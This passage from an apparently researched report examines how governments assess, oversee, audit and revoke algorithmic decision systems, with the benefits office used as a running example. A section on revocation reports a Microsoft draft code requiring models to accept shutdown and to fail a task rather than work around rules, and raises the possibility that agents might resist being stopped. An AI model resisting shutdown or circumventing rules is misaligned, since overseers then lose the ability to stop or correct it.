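The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the questionnaire that a department fills in to work out a system's impact. The current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, which cover topics such as what personal data the system uses and how easily the department could reverse a decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department is doing about the risks. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of those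 77 points can take 15 per cent off its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system at one of four levels.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Outside review before launch | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | Notice and published details of the system |
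| Explanation | General, on a website | To anyone refused a benefit or service | To anyone refused a benefit or service | To anyone refused a benefit or service |
| Who makes the final decision | The system may | The system may | A person | A person |
| Plan for when the system is unavailable | None | None | Required | Required |
| Special approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

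At every level, departments must also test the data and model for accuracy and bias before launch, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. The levels in the table follow the 2023 text. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that amendments in June 2025 improved transparency and testing and made senior officials more accountable. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting American guidance on AI risk to Canada.

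### The benefits office under Canada's rules

The directive binds only federal departments, but a city could adopt it voluntarily. It would then apply to the benefits office's fraud score, even though caseworkers make the decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* treats launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision, and it includes systems that score people in the directive's scope. EU law is less clear on this point.

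Suppose the office's answers come to 96 of the 169 points, or 57 per cent. That puts the system at Level III, so a person must make the final decision, the head of the department must approve the system, and the office needs a plan for days when the system is unavailable. Now suppose the office also earns 62 of the 77 points for its safeguards, just over 80 per cent. Its score then falls by 15 per cent to 81.6, which is 48 per cent of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II. The directive would then allow the office to let the system stop a payment without a caseworker opening the file.

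Rewarding good safeguards can be justified, but departments grade themselves. The secretariat also tells officials who do not know an answer to choose the lowest-scoring option. An office that never asked its vendor how the model works could therefore receive a lower level than one that asked and got a worrying reply. Giving unknown answers the highest score instead would give offices a reason to find out.

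Under the directive, the manager in the badly run city would have to publish an assessment before using the program, and claimants would receive notice that it played a part. The city would need a contract that let it inspect the vendor's software and bring in outside auditors. The guide also says that handing a system to another department can require a new assessment, so the second department could not quietly start using the scores to pursue debts.

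Claimants would still have reason to complain. The office must explain a particular decision only when it refuses a benefit or takes regulatory action. Clearing someone is neither, so the 1,485 honest claimants whom caseworkers cleared in the earlier calculation might never learn why the office picked them out.

The directive also excludes some kinds of agencies and systems that have been involved in failures in other countries. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, although a tax authority was responsible for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. It applies to systems from before April 2020 only if a department significantly modifies them. It also exempts systems that only automate calculations, which is how Australian officials could have described Robodebt's averaging.

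### European and American limits

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by purpose. Its high-risk class, one level below the banned uses, includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits or to reduce or reclaim them. Classifying by purpose gives an office less room to lower its own risk score. Suppliers can claim an exemption for systems that do only minor preparatory work, but not for systems that profile people, such as those that score them for fraud risk.

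The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The public body that uses it must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must assess the likely effects on people's fundamental rights. The Act also requires suppliers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias. The experiments on reviewers suggest that awareness alone will not achieve much, so the overseers' authority to stop the system may matter more.

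None of these duties has been tested in practice, because lawmakers postponed their August 2026 start. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. This amendment is separate from the proposals to loosen Article 22, which are not yet law.

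American federal agencies follow a 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect the public. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that does not comply. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a practice, for instance if following it would seriously obstruct a critical operation. Canadian departments that want an exception must ask a government-wide review board.

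American agencies seem to have used waivers rarely so far. FedScoop found that most agencies' inventories do not mention them. One of the few in use covers a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Department of Energy does not even classify as high-impact. The low number is only mildly reassuring, because an agency does not need a waiver for a system it classifies as low-impact. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that as of January 2026, OMB's guidance fully addressed only two of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified.

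The American rules are also easy to change. OMB's memo replaced the previous administration's memo, which was barely a year old, and neither required a vote in Congress.

### Assessments and notice

Impact assessments are supposed to make a system visible before it affects anyone, but Canadian departments were slow to publish theirs. Five years after the directive took effect, Western News (2024) counted only 18 published assessments. A few months later, Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, counted 22.

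It is unclear how many assessments there should have been. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in Canada's first federal register and found that agencies used 86 per cent of them internally, to work more efficiently. That leaves about 57 others, more than twice the number of assessments Kaye found. The comparison is rough, because the register came out over a year later, some internal systems help to make decisions about people, and some of the 57 may not.

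The published assessments have been useful to at least one group, immigration lawyers. Nearly half of those Kaye counted concerned the immigration department, and they were the main public source of information on its systems for one such lawyer, William Tao. The department also published an analysis of how a tool that sorted work-permit applications from young people affected different groups. Tao had not expected to see such an analysis, which helped lawyers discover that travel history and country of origin affected how the tool sorted applicants.

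Canadian officials told Kaye that the quality of assessments varied. IT departments had written many of the early ones, and quality improved when lawyers and specialists in the subject took part.

There is much less evidence that assessments change what agencies do. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), 38 students each completed one of three existing forms, including Canada's, for an imaginary AI system. Some came to see its risks differently, but students don't face the pressure to protect budgets or deliver savings that officials do. Researchers do not seem to have counted how many real projects assessments have stopped. Amsterdam completed three impact assessments for Smart Check but dropped it only after the trial on real applications. That suggests agencies should publish test results along with their assessment answers.

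Notice can fail for simpler reasons. Michigan sent its fraud questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer opened, and Centrelink's letters did not explain that it had averaged people's income. Canada requires departments to give notice through every channel they use to provide the service. That rule would have helped in Michigan, but in Australia the letters needed to show the calculation.

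### Reasons, appeals and a human decision-maker

Someone who wants to challenge a decision needs to know the reasons for it and have time to appeal. In both Australia and Michigan, the government seized tax refunds from people who owed nothing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that an agency must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their benefits. If the same rule applied to debts, an agency could not collect a disputed debt until the appeal was over. The government would lose some money to people who appeal only to delay, but it could charge them interest.

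The person hearing the appeal must be able to change the computer's result. The Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises official guidance that requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. This would help a claimant whose rent looks suspiciously low because the algorithm did not take into account that her landlord is her aunt.

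In New South Wales, cameras and software look for drivers without seatbelts. At least three people check every suspected offence before the driver gets a fine, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*. Human review probably works fairly well there because each reviewer can see in the photograph whether the driver is wearing a belt. A caseworker reading a benefits file doesn't have such clear evidence, and three hurried caseworkers might all defer to the same automated score.

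Individual appeals also achieve little if the agency keeps applying the rule that produced the error, as Centrelink did. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, proposed that departments record complaints and staff overrides of a system, and use these records to correct the system. A stricter version would require an agency that loses three times on the same point to either change the rule or appeal to a higher court.

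### Taking the power back

Most rules on revocation concern suspension. Once the postponed duties apply, a public body in the EU that has reason to think a high-risk system is endangering people's health, safety or rights will have to suspend it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict market access for general-purpose models, which can underlie such systems, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

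Suspension depends on somebody choosing to act, and officials in Australia and the Netherlands put off that choice for years. With an expiry date, the delegation would end unless somebody renewed it. If Robodebt's authorisation had lasted two years from July 2015, ministers would have had to renew it in July 2017, after tribunals had rejected income averaging about 29 times. They might have renewed it anyway, especially as an official misled the Ombudsman that same year. Legislatures do renew expiring powers, as the US Congress did in 2012, 2018 and 2024 with a law on surveillance of foreigners' communications. But each renewal forced a public debate, and Robodebt's ministers never had a fixed date on which they had to face one.

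A city's contract with a supplier needs an exit clause that gives the city its data in a usable format, a period in which it can keep running the old model, and the supplier's help in moving to another. Canada's 2023 text required suppliers to hand over every released version of their software so that the government could inspect it later. These copies would help in a lawsuit, but a city with a copy of a model may still be unable to run or retrain it.

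Few agencies seem to have started negotiating such terms. Auditors in New South Wales examined ten agencies with significant AI use, and only one had considered AI in its purchasing documents and contracts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urges American agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones, which suggests that many agencies learn about bad terms on their own.

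Keeping staff who can do the work is the most expensive measure and has the least legal support. Canada comes closest to requiring this by requiring a plan for when a Level III or IV system is unavailable, though the 2024 consultation draft left that requirement out. Such plans are mainly for outages. An office can ask claimants to wait during a two-day outage, but if its supplier goes bankrupt, it may have to work by hand for a year.

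Revoking power from an AI agent also depends on how the agent behaves when somebody tries to stop it. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that models would have to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027, so nobody can yet say whether models will follow it. If they do, the benefits office could switch off the agent that answers appeals, but it would still need people ready to answer them.

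### What auditors found

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) is among the clearest tests of compliance. The government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the auditors drew one up and applied it to nine algorithms at nine organisations. Three met every requirement, including one that helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive, so an algorithm with serious consequences can evidently pass.

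The other six failed for different reasons. The police did not check for bias in the system they used to predict where crime would occur. The office responsible for identity data had outsourced an algorithm that assesses passport photographs and could not verify that the algorithm worked correctly. Six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. The auditors had chosen algorithms with a large impact and a high risk of misuse, so the results do not mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms fall short.

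The minister responsible for digital policy promised improvements, but the Netherlands Court of Audit found the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". Its broader study, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), found that organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half their AI systems and did not know whether 35 per cent of those in use were meeting expectations.

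In 2025 the Australian National Audit Office found similar gaps at the country's tax office, which had 43 AI models of its own in use in May 2024. In August 2024, 74 per cent of its models lacked a completed data ethics assessment, although the tax office's own rules required one. The auditors also found no evidence that the tax office was monitoring the performance of the 14 models it had introduced most recently. The tax office accepted all seven of the auditors' recommendations and planned to have a monitoring system by December 2026.

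The New South Wales results look better. Of 15 AI projects that auditors reviewed, 13 had gone through the state's assessment, and the other two predated it. But the Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) covers agencies that, according to the office, did not consistently register their uses of AI, and auditors cannot review unrecorded projects.

Most institutions in Lithuania do not carry out impact assessments, according to the National Audit Office of Lithuania. It was one of 12 national audit offices that examined government AI together between May 2024 and December 2025 (National Audit Office of Estonia, 2026). Their shared list of more than 92 questions should make it easier to compare countries if the offices repeat the exercise.

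These audits mainly establish whether an agency has the right documents and procedures. Neither a missing ethics assessment nor a complete file shows whether a model works well or leads the agency to accuse honest people. Auditors could learn more by also redoing some of the decisions. With a random sample of 200 cases, they could estimate the share of wrong decisions to within about seven percentage points. In 2016, recalculating 200 Robodebts from payslips would have exposed the problem with averaging, even if all the paperwork had been in order.

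### When the supplier sets the limits

Most of these rules are meant to control the public body, on the assumption that the supplier will follow the contract. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began when Anthropic, the supplier, tried to limit the state by seeking assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

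The courts have disagreed about this. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company asked for a rehearing in October. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

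Each side has a point about control. Voters can remove a government but not a company's directors, and a supplier that can change what a model will do has the same kind of power over the Pentagon as the vendor has over the badly run city. Lazar objected that Google and Apple made a choice about contact tracing that belonged to public authorities, and the same objection applies here. But the people the military might watch have no part in negotiating its contracts. If the government accepts no restrictions from its suppliers, those people have to rely on existing law and officials' restraint.

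Such limits would be better set in law than in a contract. If Congress banned AI-assisted mass surveillance, the ban would apply whichever company supplied the model, and a court could enforce it. It would also satisfy the Pentagon's reasonable demand that elected institutions decide what the military may do. Until such a law exists, the supplier's terms may be the only specific limit, and they are weak because the company can drop them to win the next contract, or the government can buy from a competitor that doesn't ask for them.

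### Giving the public a decision to make

Members of the public could also help to set the limits. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya et al., 2025) presents the Democracy Levels framework, which grades companies and other organisations that make decisions about AI. The grades run from zero to five, according to how much of the decision-making an organisation has transferred to a democratic process. An organisation at level zero decides everything itself, and it moves up as the public's conclusions become harder for it to ignore.

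The framework is useful because "public participation" can mean very different things. In the benefits office, it could mean a survey that the manager reads and then ignores, or a panel of residents, chosen by lot and including some claimants, whose decision binds the office.

Such a panel would have to choose the score's threshold. At the current threshold, the office catches 900 of 1,000 cheats and wrongly flags 4,950 honest people. Suppose a higher threshold would catch 700 cheats and wrongly flag 1,980 honest people. The office would miss 200 more cheats but spare 2,970 honest people an investigation. No statistician can say which is better, because the answer depends on how bad it is to investigate an honest person. At present, a contractor may choose the threshold without telling anyone.

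Residents who never claim benefits would probably outnumber claimants on a binding panel and might choose a harsh threshold, so claimants would still need a right of appeal. A city with a hundred systems could not assemble a panel for each, but it could reserve panels for the few that affect many people's incomes and leave the others to the council. The framework offers a way to compare such arrangements, but it is not evidence that they produce better decisions.

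### Delay, box-ticking and competition

The main complaint about rules like these is that they delay useful systems, and the delay can do harm. If Kleinberg and colleagues are right about bail in New York, a year spent assessing their program would have meant another year of needless jailing. Governments can shorten the delay by giving reviewers a deadline and by requiring little of low-impact systems, as Canada does at Level I. But skipping the checks can cost more than doing them. Robodebt's two settlements could come to A$660 million, on top of the money the government had to refund.

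Some critics doubt that the rules do much even when agencies follow them. Das and colleagues fear that Canada's register could turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise", because it describes what systems can do but leaves out how officials use them and how uncertain the results are. The Australian tax office did not complete most of its own forms. Still, Tao's experience shows that a published document can help people it may not have been written for. Rules are less likely to become box-ticking if they require something an outsider can check, such as the number of planted errors caseworkers caught or the date the office last ran without the system.

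The objection that competition punishes whoever is careful is harder to answer. It applies to companies and armies, though hardly to a benefits office, which does not compete for claimants. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken human oversight generally. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is some evidence for this, since the company asked for limits and ended up with a designation that makes it harder to sell to the government. Countries face this pressure too, and the EU defended its postponement of the high-risk duties partly as a way to help European companies compete.

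Common rules remove much of the disadvantage of being careful, because competitors have to follow them too. Countries would need treaties to set such rules among themselves, and treaties take years. Public bodies in one country can do something similar much sooner by buying together. A vendor that can refuse one city's request for an exit clause and a copy of the model is less likely to refuse if its 20 largest customers all ask for the same terms.
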